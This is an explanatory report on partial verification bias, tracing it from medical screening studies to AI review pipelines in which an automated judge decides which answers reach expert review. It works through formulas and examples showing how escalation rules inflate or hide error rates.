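# Partial verification bias: measuring accuracy when only escalated items get expert review

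## What partial verification bias is and where it was first noticed

Partial verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when evaluators know the truth about only some of the items, and the test's own result helped determine which ones. The problem first drew attention in medicine, where researchers evaluating a scan or a blood test often have a firm diagnosis only for the patients whose result looked suspicious. It can occur wherever a cheap check sorts many items and only a few get a more expensive examination.

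Screening for prostate cancer starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. The test is cheap enough to offer to every man who attends. The definitive examination is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue with a needle and a pathologist examines it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) reports that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Doctors therefore learn very little about the men below the threshold, some of whom have cancer. A researcher who uses biopsy records to estimate what share of cancers the blood test catches will find hardly any of the cancers it missed.

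### The 2×2 table and what it takes to fill it

Medical papers call the cheap test the index test and the definitive examination the reference standard or gold standard. This report uses terms that also suit documents or computer code. The cheap test is a first-stage check that every item goes through, and the definitive examination is a gold-standard review, whose verdict counts as the truth. The check flags items it classifies as positive, meaning diseased or faulty, and passes the rest. A faulty item that passes is a miss, or false negative.

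Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives a hypothetical example. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill, and the check flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. If all 1,000 have the gold-standard review, the counts fill a two-by-two table.

| | Truly ill (faulty) | Truly healthy (sound) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

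These counts give five standard measures. The last column below applies to a review team that examines every flagged item and no others.

| Measure | Definition | Value here | Computable if nobody reviews passed items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are faulty | 100/1,000 = 10% | No |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of faulty items that the check flags | 80/100 = 80% | No |
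| Specificity | Share of sound items that the check passes | 810/900 = 90% | No |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged items that are faulty | 80/170 = 47% | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | Share of passed items that are sound | 810/830 = 98% | No |

The pattern in the last column arises because the predictive values are calculated from the table's rows, and sensitivity and specificity from its columns. A team that reviews only flagged items can fill in the whole top row. It knows that 830 people passed but not how many of them are ill, and every measure except the positive predictive value depends on that number. The team can say only that prevalence is at least 80 in 1,000.

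A group's verification rate is the share of its items that receive gold-standard review, written v1 for flagged items and v0 for passed ones. In the case just described, v1 is 100% and v0 is zero. The team could still compute an apparent sensitivity, which is the sensitivity among reviewed items alone. It would be 80 out of 80, or 100%. With the same verification rates, any other check that flagged at least one ill person would also have an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

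Even the positive predictive value depends on how flagged items are chosen for expert review. If the team has time for only half of them and picks at random, the estimate stays sound, though less precise. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the estimate is no longer sound when other information about the patient also influences who gets the reference standard. If doctors biopsy only the flagged patients who also have worrying symptoms, they will find more disease than they would among all flagged patients.

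In many medical studies, v0 is low but not zero. Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, whose 2005 data Alonzo reproduces, gave stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under strain, to 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Afterwards, 62.5% of patients with a positive result and 6.9% of those with a negative result had the definitive examination of the coronary arteries. The gap was narrower in *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (2026), a hospital study of a test for hidden blood in the stool, where doctors examined 71% of the positive patients and 29% of the negative ones by endoscopy.

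### Names and history

Alonzo credits the term "work-up bias" to a 1978 paper by the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein. A work-up is the series of further examinations that a doctor orders after a first finding, and the bias arises because the finding under study influences who gets those examinations. Alonzo credits the term "verification bias" to Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, who in 1983 also published a correction that estimates what full review would have shown.

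Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list referral bias and ascertainment bias as further synonyms. Writers also differ over what "verification bias" covers. O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Verification bias*, use it for both partial verification, where some patients receive no reference test, and differential verification, where some receive a different one. Kohn and colleagues, following earlier work by Lijmer and colleagues, add "partial" to distinguish the first from the second.

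A large study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, is an example of differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that 131 patients had normal or near-normal scans. Of these, 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, which was the gold standard. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of any evidence of an embolism during follow-up. Every patient was classified, but a small clot that dissolved unnoticed would count as disease under angiography and as no disease under follow-up, so an accuracy figure that pools the two groups mixes two definitions of disease.

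Kohn and colleagues define partial verification bias by two conditions. Patients with a positive result are more likely to get the gold standard, and only patients who got it enter the study. Researchers may meet the first condition on purpose but avoid the second by keeping everyone in the analysis. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (2026), a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, the investigators gave a confirmatory heart scan to every child who screened positive but only to a random sample of those who screened negative. They identified partial verification bias as a consequence of this design, kept all the screened children in the analysis and estimated the missing diagnoses statistically. If they had dropped the children who weren't scanned, the study would have met both conditions.

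### Why reviewers leave items unchecked

Cost is the most common reason for verifying only some results, and in screening it is close to decisive. Cronin and Vickers observe that screening a healthy population for a disease without symptoms leads, by definition, to further examination only for people who test positive. If a programme gave everyone the definitive examination, it would not need the cheaper screening test.

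Sometimes the examination is too dangerous to perform on every patient. De Groot and colleagues give the example of angiography for pulmonary embolism, which is invasive and can cause serious complications. Doctors now consider it unethical for patients at low risk, such as those with few clinical signs and a negative blood test for clotting. As a result, nobody can ethically check whether the earlier tests were right about the patients they cleared.

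In other cases, a negative result leaves nothing specific to examine. Before surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, doctors may use a PET scan, which shows tissue that takes up unusually large amounts of a radioactive sugar, to look for tumours elsewhere in the body. They can biopsy a bright spot. When the scan shows none, they face a question that more funding would not answer, which de Groot and colleagues put as "where to biopsy?"

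Patients and doctors also sometimes decline verification. In a study of prostate screening that de Groot and colleagues cite, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, but 54 of the 145 did not have one, for reasons nobody recorded. Missing reasons make the bias harder to correct, because a statistician can allow for a known rule about who gets reviewed much more easily than for an unknown one. Alonzo notes that deliberate gaps in verification are more typical of studies planned in advance, while unintended gaps are more common in studies that use old records.

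In studies of old records, the selection can also be hidden in the entry requirements. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. Its gold standard was an inflamed appendix found at operation, so all 1,366 children in it had undergone an appendectomy. The pain was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without, which makes it look useless as a sign. But surgeons had seldom operated on a child without the pain, and the children they sent home, with or without appendicitis, were not in the data.

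### How often medical researchers missed it

Several groups have counted how many published studies of medical tests had verification bias. Greenes and Begg made an early count, covering 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, citing a textbook by Zhou and colleagues, reports that 26% had the bias and that their authors did not recognise it. *Verification Bias*, a radiology article on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the knee, describes the same result as "at least 26%" with potential bias, which makes the figure a minimum and leaves open whether each study was actually biased.

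Broemeling also gives the most striking of the later figures, that 54% of 112 studies did not meet the standard for avoiding work-up bias. It comes from Reid, Lachs and Feinstein (1995), *Use of Methodological Standards in Diagnostic-Test Research*. Feinstein was the co-author of the 1978 paper. They searched four prominent general medical journals from 1978 to 1993 and scored each eligible study against seven methodological standards. Their abstract reports that 46% of the studies met the work-up bias standard, and the 54% is the remainder. It counts every study that fell short, whether or not its authors were aware of it.

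Practice improved over those years. Cronin and Vickers report that, in the same review, 29% of studies from 1978–81 avoided the bias, compared with 62% of those from 1990–93. The article on knee MRI repeats these percentages but describes them as the share of studies that corrected for the bias, which is much rarer than avoiding it.

Reviews of single specialties have found very different rates of verification bias. Broemeling cites one by Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein in which 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease had it. Broemeling also cites a paediatric review in which at least a third of 54 studies had unrecognised verification bias. Cronin and Vickers give 15 of 42 for the same review, a similar proportion but a different total.

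In a more recent count, Petscavage, Richardson and Carr (2011), in *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error*, read three years of four radiology journals and found 776 articles that used sensitivity or specificity as an outcome. Of these, 211 (27%) had potential verification bias, ranging from 13% in one journal to 36% in another. Only 17% of the affected articles acknowledged it.

A count of potentially biased studies can include studies whose figures were not distorted, as the knee article shows. It classed a study as potentially biased if surgery had not checked every patient's scan result, and all 39 studies of torn knee cartilage met that description. Only nine mentioned the possibility of bias. Just seven of the 39 gave enough information to test whether their published figures were distorted. One showed definite bias, two showed none, and for the other four the answer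 depended on how common the injury was. The surveys are good evidence that researchers often reported accuracy from selectively reviewed patients without mentioning it, but weaker evidence about how wrong the resulting figures were, since most of the articles left out the numbers needed to work that out.

### The same structure in a review pipeline

Suppose a team wants to find the faulty answers among many thousands that an AI system has written. An automated judge, typically a language model with grading instructions, reads every answer. The answers it flags go to crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay and need no special training. If the crowd workers disagree about an answer, it goes to an expert. In this sequence, called a cascade, each tier settles some items and escalates the rest to a more expensive reviewer.

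The judge is the first-stage check, and the expert performs the gold-standard review. An answer that the judge passes never reaches the expert, so v0 is zero, as it is for men with a low PSA. Crowd workers in the middle tier settle some of the flagged answers themselves, so v1 falls below 100%, and only the disputed answers reach the expert. Expert review then depends on more than the judge's result, and de Groot and colleagues warn that the predictive values are also biased in that case. If the team counts the crowd's verdict as the truth for the answers the crowd settled, and the expert's verdict for the others, it has differential verification as well.

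The survey percentages describe medical journals, so they do not carry over, but the definitions do because they only involve counting. How well the reasons for partial review carry over depends on the length of the output. Reading an answer harms nobody, and an expert can read a passed answer as easily as a flagged one, so the cost of the expert's time is almost the only obstacle to reviewing short answers. Long outputs are harder because an expert reviewing a large computer program that the judge has passed has no marked function to start from, much like a surgeon whose scan shows no bright spot.

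## Why checking only flagged items inflates sensitivity

In a cascade, the expert reviews many of the faults the judge caught but few or none of those it missed. Most misses are therefore not counted, and apparent sensitivity rises towards 100%. Two formulas give the size of the error.

### The two formulas

Let Se be the check's true sensitivity and Sp its true specificity. As before, v1 and v0 are the verification rates of flagged and passed items. We assume reviewers choose items based only on the flag, so within each group a faulty item is as likely to be reviewed as a sound one.

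Suppose F items are faulty. The check flags F·Se of them, and reviewers examine v1·F·Se. The check misses the other F·(1 − Se), and reviewers examine v0·F·(1 − Se). Apparent sensitivity is the number of reviewed catches divided by the number of all reviewed faults. F cancels, which leaves:

**Apparent sensitivity = v1·Se / (v1·Se + v0·(1 − Se))**

For sound items the effect runs the other way. The check correctly passes a share Sp of them, and reviewers examine these at the low rate v0. It wrongly flags the remaining 1 − Sp, and reviewers examine those at the high rate v1. So the reviewed sample has too many false alarms:

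**Apparent specificity = v0·Sp / (v0·Sp + v1·(1 − Sp))**

When reviewers check the same share of flagged and passed items (v1 = v0), both formulas return the true values, even if that share is small. When the rates differ, the bias depends only on their ratio. A sensitivity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the check catches a fault. Selective review multiplies the odds for sensitivity by v1/v0 and divides the odds for specificity by the same number. If reviewers examine flagged items at ten times the rate of passed ones, 4 to 1 becomes 40 to 1, which is a measured sensitivity of 97.6%.

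Neither formula contains the number of items, so a team that processes a million answers gets the same wrong figure as a team that processes ten thousand with the same review rates, but with a narrower margin of error.

### Ten thousand answers

Take an invented pipeline in which an automated judge reads 10,000 answers, 500 of them faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 475 | 875 |
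| **Passed** | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The judge's true sensitivity is 400/500, or 80%, and its true specificity is 9,025/9,500, or 95%.

Suppose experts review all 875 flagged answers and no others. Then v0 is zero, so the second term in the denominator of the first formula disappears and Se cancels, leaving an apparent sensitivity of 100%. This also explains the 100% in the earlier example of 1,000 people. The judge would get the same result even if it had caught only five of the 500 faults. Apparent specificity is zero, because the only sound answers the experts saw were ones the judge had wrongly flagged.

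Statisticians call this case "extreme verification bias." *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses the term for data on pairs of tests in which no patient who was negative on both has a verified diagnosis. It concludes that the tests' true and false positive fractions cannot be estimated from such data. The problem also occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews three studies of how well police officers can tell that someone has taken drugs. In two of them, the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had already failed the officers' evaluation.

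Flagged items can also be the promising ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers a language model that screens candidate solutions to open scientific problems and passes only those it accepts to humans. The misses are the valid solutions it rejects, and the paper's main requirement is that these make up no more than a set fraction of all valid solutions. The humans' ordinary work cannot show whether the model meets this requirement, because they never see a rejected candidate.

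Now suppose the experts also review a random 4% of the 9,125 passed answers. Of these 365 answers, four will be faulty on average. Apparent sensitivity is then 400/404, or 99.0%, and apparent specificity is 361/836, or 43.2%. The sensitivity figure has barely moved, and even eight misses in the sample, twice the expected number, would lower it only to 98.0%. The error comes from the calculation, since Begg and Greenes's correction recovers the true 80% from the same reviews when the sample contains the expected four misses.

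The next table applies the formulas to other review rates and to two weaker judges.

| v0/v1 | Apparent sensitivity, true value 80% | Apparent sensitivity, true value 50% | Apparent sensitivity, true value 20% | Apparent specificity, true value 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.25 | 94.1% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.1 | 97.6% | 90.9% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
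| 0.04 | 99.0% | 96.2% | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The inflation is largest for weak judges. At a ratio of 0.01, a judge that catches one fault in five appears to catch 96%. The differences between judges also shrink. Two judges with true sensitivities of 80% and 50% appear less than three points apart at a ratio of 0.04.

### What it does to real figures

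*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses records of 2,688 patients who had a SPECT scan, which images the heart using a radioactive tracer. Doctors sent 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan for angiography (30%), but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan (3.5%). Among the verified patients, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 14.4%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 81.9% and specificity rose to 59.2%. The corrected values are estimates that assume only the scan result influenced who had angiography.

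The bias can reverse a test's apparent strengths and weaknesses. In a hypothetical example from Cronin and Vickers, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal image, and doctors biopsy 75 of them and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal images and find disease in five. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%, which suggests that the test rarely misses disease but raises many false alarms. The corrected values are 57% and 91%, so the test misses many cases but raises few false alarms.

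A balanced sample can hide the problem because it looks fair. *An online tool for correcting verification bias when validating electronic phenotyping algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2023) discusses programs that search health records for patients with a given disease. People often test such a program by reading, say, 50 records it flagged and 50 it did not flag. They do this because a random sample can contain too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. If 2% of patients have the disease, 500 random records will contain about ten cases.

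But reviewing equal numbers of flagged and passed records usually means reviewing the two groups at different rates. In an example that Bhasin and colleagues constructed, the program flags 100 of 1,100 patients and passes the other 1,000, so reviewing 50 records from each group gives review rates of 50% and 5%. The readers find 49 true cases among the flagged records and three among the passed ones. Counting only those 100 records gives a sensitivity of 94.2%, and adjusting for the review rates gives 62.0%. In their simulations, the error grew as the disease became rarer. The first formula has no term for prevalence, but in a balanced design v0/v1 equals the number of flagged records divided by the number of passed ones, and that ratio usually shrinks when fewer patients are ill.

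The direction of the error is harder to predict for overall accuracy, the share of items that the check classifies correctly. In the example from Bhasin and colleagues, the reviewed records slightly overstate it, at 96.0% against an adjusted 94.4%. In the running example, the 1,240 reviewed answers severely understate it, at 61.4% against a true 94.3%. Overall accuracy is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by the size of the flagged and passed groups, and selective review gives the flagged group too much weight. This raises the average if the check is right more often about flagged items than about passed ones, and lowers it if the check is right less often. Bhasin and colleagues warn that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, probably needs correction too. In the running example, the reviewed answers give an F1 score of 62.5%, while the true value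 is 58.2%.

In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) say that researchers validating health-record algorithms often review every flagged patient but only some of the others, or none. These researchers then often leave out sensitivity and specificity, or estimate them from a small convenience sample without accounting for how they chose it. Tang and colleagues recommend reviewing all flagged patients and a random sample of the rest, then using the misses in that sample to estimate the total among all unflagged patients.

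*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), for example, made an adjustment of this kind in an audit of AI agents. People checked three AI judges on ten runs each: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had passed and three borderline ones. The researchers then weighted precision and recall by the size of each group in the full set of audits. Weighting removes the bias, but ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. One judge had an estimated recall of 100%, and the paper presents the exercise as a way to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, not to set a tight limit on its error rate.

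### Counting unreviewed items as sound

The formulas apply when a team drops unreviewed items from the calculation. Another shortcut is to keep those items and assume they are sound. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy*, describe this as the standard analysis in trials that compare two cancer screening tests. Participants with a suspicious result, or with symptoms during follow-up, have a biopsy, and the investigators count everyone else as free of disease. Ringham and colleagues note that the resulting error in sensitivity may be large, while the error in specificity is negligible.

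Among the 10,000 answers, this shortcut counts the 96 undiscovered misses as sound. Apparent sensitivity is still 99.0%, but apparent specificity is now 95%, which is almost exactly right because 96 extra answers hardly matter among more than 9,000 sound ones. In one respect the shortcut is more dangerous than dropping the unreviewed answers, because 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity look like the results of a very good judge. Dropping the unreviewed answers gives a specificity of 43%, which is strange enough to make someone ask how the sample was selected.

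### Why the predictive values survive, and when they do not

Each predictive value comes from a single row of the table, so reviewing all of that row, or a random sample of it, gives a fair estimate whatever happens in the other row. In the running example, the experts find 400 faulty answers among the 875 flagged, a positive predictive value of 45.7%. They find 361 sound answers among the 365 passed ones they reviewed, a negative predictive value of 98.9%, the same as in the full table. For the same reason, Arifin and Yusof get the same predictive values for the heart scan before and after correction.

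This makes precision (positive predictive value) the safest figure for a pipeline that reviews only flagged items. But it describes only the batch it was measured on, because it changes with prevalence. If 1% of a new batch were faulty instead of 5%, the same judge's precision would fall from 45.7% to about 14%, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity.

The protection ends when reviewers also use other signs of trouble to choose what to check. In the situation that UCSF's *Effect of verification bias on predictive value* (2016), a draft textbook section, considers most common, doctors order the definitive examination for a few patients with a negative result because something else, such as the patient's history, suggests the result is wrong. Those patients are more likely to be ill than the others who tested negative, so the negative predictive value comes out too low.

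Suppose the experts choose their 365 passed answers from those that users complained about, and find 20 faulty instead of four. The negative predictive value then appears to be 94.5%. Applying that figure to all 9,125 passed answers gives an estimate of about 500 misses, five times the real number.

When experts review only some of the flagged items, the measured positive predictive value can be too high or too low. UCSF suggests asking why some patients with a positive result did not get the gold standard. Doctors may have thought the result was a false alarm, or they may have been so sure of the disease that they didn't confirm it. If the experts skip 200 flagged answers that are obviously fine, the measured value rises from 45.7% to 59.3%. If they skip 200 that are obviously faulty, it falls to 29.6%. Without a record of why answers were skipped, nobody can tell which has happened.

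For example, pathologists usually confirm the diagnosis of a thyroid nodule only if surgeons remove it. Patients whose doctors merely watch the nodule probably have less cancer, and they drop out of the study data. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis of indeterminate thyroid nodules*, a review of such studies, says this should raise positive predictive values and lower negative predictive values. It also says that the results of AI models trained and tested on surgical patients are probably optimistic.

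### Scores with a movable threshold

Many checks produce a score and flag items that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve summarises it as the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

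Suppose the judge in the running example gives each answer one of four scores and flags the top two.

| Score | Faulty | Sound | Faulty, reviewed | Sound, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (flagged) | 250 | 75 | 250 | 75 |
| High (flagged) | 150 | 400 | 150 | 400 |
| Low (passed) | 75 | 1,425 | 3 | 57 |
| Lowest (passed) | 25 | 7,600 | 1 | 304 |

The area under the curve depends heavily on which answers enter the calculation.

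| Answers used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All 10,000, with their true status | 0.941 |
| All flagged answers and a random 4% of the passed ones | 0.844 |
| Flagged answers only | 0.734 |
| All 10,000, with every passed answer counted as sound | 0.987 |

Selective review inflates sensitivity, but it can also make the area under the curve too small. Most of the judge's successes are low scores given to thousands of sound answers, and the reviewed sample leaves out nearly all of them. The judge is then measured mainly on the harder task of telling faulty answers from sound ones that already looked suspicious. Alonzo describes this as the usual effect of dropping unverified patients, with sensitivity and the false positive rate too high at every threshold and the area too low. Counting the passed answers as sound instead makes the area too large, because the judge's worst errors, faulty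 answers with low scores, are counted as successes.

An older simulation study, Diamond's *Affirmative Actions* (1991), suggested that the area under the ROC curve was a safe measure. Diamond varied how strongly a hypothetical test's result influenced who was verified. The observed sensitivity and false positive rate were badly wrong, but the biased points still lay along the test's true ROC curve, and the areas calculated from them were within 2% of the correct ones.

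The odds version of the formulas helps explain this. Selective review multiplies the odds of flagging a faulty item and the odds of flagging a sound item by the same factor, v1/v0, so their ratio does not change. In the running example, the ratio is 76 both in the full table and among the 1,240 reviewed answers. Selective review therefore moves a point along a curve on which this ratio is constant, and many tests have ROC curves of roughly that shape. This argument applies to a single threshold that also determines which items get reviewed, but not when a team fixes one review rule and then calculates the whole curve from the reviewed items, as in the table of areas above.

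Diamond also found an exception. The area was systematically wrong when the test result and the other information that influenced verification were related among patients with one outcome but not among patients with the other. An automated judge could meet this condition if, for example, users tended to complain about the same faulty answers that it flagged, while their complaints about sound answers were unrelated to its scores.

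Dropping unreviewed items can also make the area too large. The direction of the bias depends on how accurate the test is and on the rule for choosing whom to verify, as Alonzo notes, citing Alonzo and Pepe (2005), *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test in the presence of verification bias*. If the experts reviewed equal shares of the answers with the highest and lowest scores and none in between, the area in the running example would be 0.950, slightly above the true 0.941. If they reviewed only the uncertain answers in the middle, it would be 0.724.

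## How escalation rules in AI review pipelines decide which errors stay hidden

In the examples so far, the judge's flag decided which items reached an expert. Many AI review pipelines use other rules. Some escalate items on which the judge has low confidence, and others run several judges and escalate items on which they disagree. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes AI systems that determine how events people bet on turned out. Its design uses both disagreement among AI agents and their confidence as signals for calling in a human.

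Each escalation rule keeps different errors away from the experts. The effect on reported accuracy also depends on whether the team leaves unescalated items out of the calculation or counts the judge's verdicts on them as correct.

| Escalation rule | Errors no expert sees | Figures from escalated items alone | Figures if all other verdicts count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the judge flags | Misses | Sensitivity too high, specificity too low | Sensitivity too high, specificity almost right |
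| Items the judge is unsure of | Confident misses and confident false alarms | Accuracy too low | Accuracy too high |
| Items that several judges dispute | Misses and false alarms that all the judges share | Accuracy too low | Accuracy too high |

The two lower rows are based on the assumption that a judge is right more often when it is confident, and that a group of judges is right more often when its members agree.

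### Escalating what the judge flags

Experts who review only flagged items see every false alarm and no misses. This is most harmful when a team uses the reviews to adjust the judge. In the running example, the judge gives each answer one of four scores and flags the top two. Experts find 475 false alarms, 400 of them with the lower of the two flagged scores, so the team starts flagging only the highest score. False alarms drop to 75, and precision rises from 45.7% to 76.9%. True sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, but apparent sensitivity stays at 100%, so the change looks like an improvement to the team.

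### Escalating what the judge is unsure of

Suppose another judge labels 10,000 items as faulty or sound and gives each verdict a confidence score. It is confident on 9,000 items and right on 97% of them. It is unsure about the other 1,000 and right on 60% of those. The unsure items go to crowd workers, who settle 800 and get 40 of these wrong. They pass the other 200 to experts, whose verdicts count as the truth. For the table, suppose also that the judge is equally accurate on the items the crowd settles and those the experts settle.

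| | Items | Judge right | Judge wrong | Errors in the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident, never escalated** | 9,000 | 8,730 | 270 | 270 |
| **Unsure, settled by crowd workers** | 800 | 480 | 320 | 40 |
| **Unsure, settled by experts** | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 9,330 | 670 | 310 |

The judge's true accuracy is 93.3%. The escalated items alone suggest 60%, and counting the confident verdicts as correct gives 96.0%.

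The final output contains 310 errors, 270 of them in items that nobody escalated. If the team assumes that unreviewed items are right and accepts the crowd's labels, it will record no errors. Having experts recheck everything the crowd settled would reveal the crowd's 40 errors, but the team might then report an error rate of 0.4% for the whole pipeline, when the true rate is 3.1%.

Escalating the items the judge is unsure of also biases measured sensitivity downward, the reverse of the usual bias. If the judge is equally accurate on the faulty and sound items it is unsure of, its sensitivity among escalated items is about 60%. A team that escalates only flagged items would measure 100% for the same judge.

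How well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones varies by task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used nine sets of human-graded material, seven of them graded mostly on ordered scales. On those seven, the paper measured how well the confidence of one decision model, Jev, predicted whether its verdicts were correct. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets, but 0.49, no better than guessing, on a set of essays by English learners. If a pipeline escalated Jev's least confident verdicts on those essays, they would be close to a random sample, so Jev's accuracy on them would be a fair estimate of its accuracy on all the essays. But the rule would catch no more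 errors than escalating verdicts at random.

A second judge may miss most of the confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with the verdicts of three language models from other companies. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%, judging by how often the models gave the same wrong answer on comparable items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%.

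Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on items that several people had graded, and the graders had disagreed with each other on 62 of those. But the pattern held when Rao and Callison-Burch ran the language models with more reasoning effort and when they used each company's more expensive model.

In simulated pipelines, Jev judged every item and a language model took over when Jev's confidence was low. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single judge's, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. But on seven of the nine sets in the main runs, a pipeline that matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much.

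### Escalating what several judges dispute

A dispute rule, which escalates only the items on which judges disagree, works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Faults that both judges miss never reach an expert. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of 500 faults. If their misses are independent, both judges miss 4% of the faults, or 20. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16r. At a correlation of 0.39, that is 10.2%, or 51 faults.

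Disputed items also cannot show how good either judge is. Only one judge caught each disputed fault, so their sensitivities on these items add up to 100%. Two excellent judges could each score 50%, and so could two poor ones. The comparison can show which judge catches more faults, but not how many both miss.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often a panel agrees on a wrong answer. Nine language models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

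A rule that escalates only disputed items would miss the 29 items on which every model gave the same wrong answer. It would catch 22 others on which every model was wrong, because there the models split between the two wrong answers. It would also create a lot of work for experts, since the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. The majority vote was right on 63.1% of the disputed items and 72.0% of all items. Measuring accuracy only on disputed items would therefore understate the majority vote's overall accuracy, while counting every agreed item as correct would overstate it, at 74.9%.

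Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. The average correlation in the panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Choosing models from different developers helped little, as the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous because they came from a collection made to study disagreement among people, so judges may share fewer errors on other tasks. But the panel was worth only 1.99 independent votes on a test in which judges chose the better of two answers and the majority was right 92.7% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was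 stronger among the most accurate models tested, so agreement among better judges is not necessarily safer to rely on.

### How misses compound across tiers

In a cascade that starts with flags, each later tier can drop items but cannot recover those that an earlier tier did not escalate. Suppose the judge in the running example flags 400 of the 500 faulty answers, or 80%. Crowd workers read the flagged answers and uphold 90% of the real faults, which leaves 360, so the cascade has caught 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the faults. Experts read only the answers whose flags the crowd upheld. Because both earlier tiers caught every fault the experts see, the judge, the crowd and the whole cascade all have an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

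Suppose the crowd also rejects 380 of the judge's 475 false alarms. The 10,000 answers then fall into three groups.

| Group | Answers | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upheld by the crowd, read by experts** | 455 | 360 | 79.1% |
| **Flagged by the judge, dropped by the crowd** | 420 | 40 | 9.5% |
| **Passed by the judge** | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1% |

Adding the crowd raises the share of expert-read answers that are faulty from 45.7% to 79.1%, but lowers the share of faults that the pipeline catches from 80% to 72%. The team can see only the first change in its ordinary records.

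The crowd's misses are much easier to find than the judge's. An expert who reads 100 answers the crowd dropped will find nine or ten faults on average, compared with about one in 100 answers the judge passed. A team that spot-checks only the crowd's rejections can therefore measure the crowd's 90% sensitivity with relatively few expert reviews, but may mistake it for the sensitivity of the whole pipeline. Most of the missed faults, 100 out of 140, are among the answers the judge passed.

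Multiplying the rates is valid only if the crowd workers' 90% applies to faults the judge has already flagged. They might catch a smaller share of faults in general, because the judge probably flags the more obvious ones. The losses also grow with the number of tiers. Four tiers that each keep 95% of the faults they receive would together keep 81.5%.

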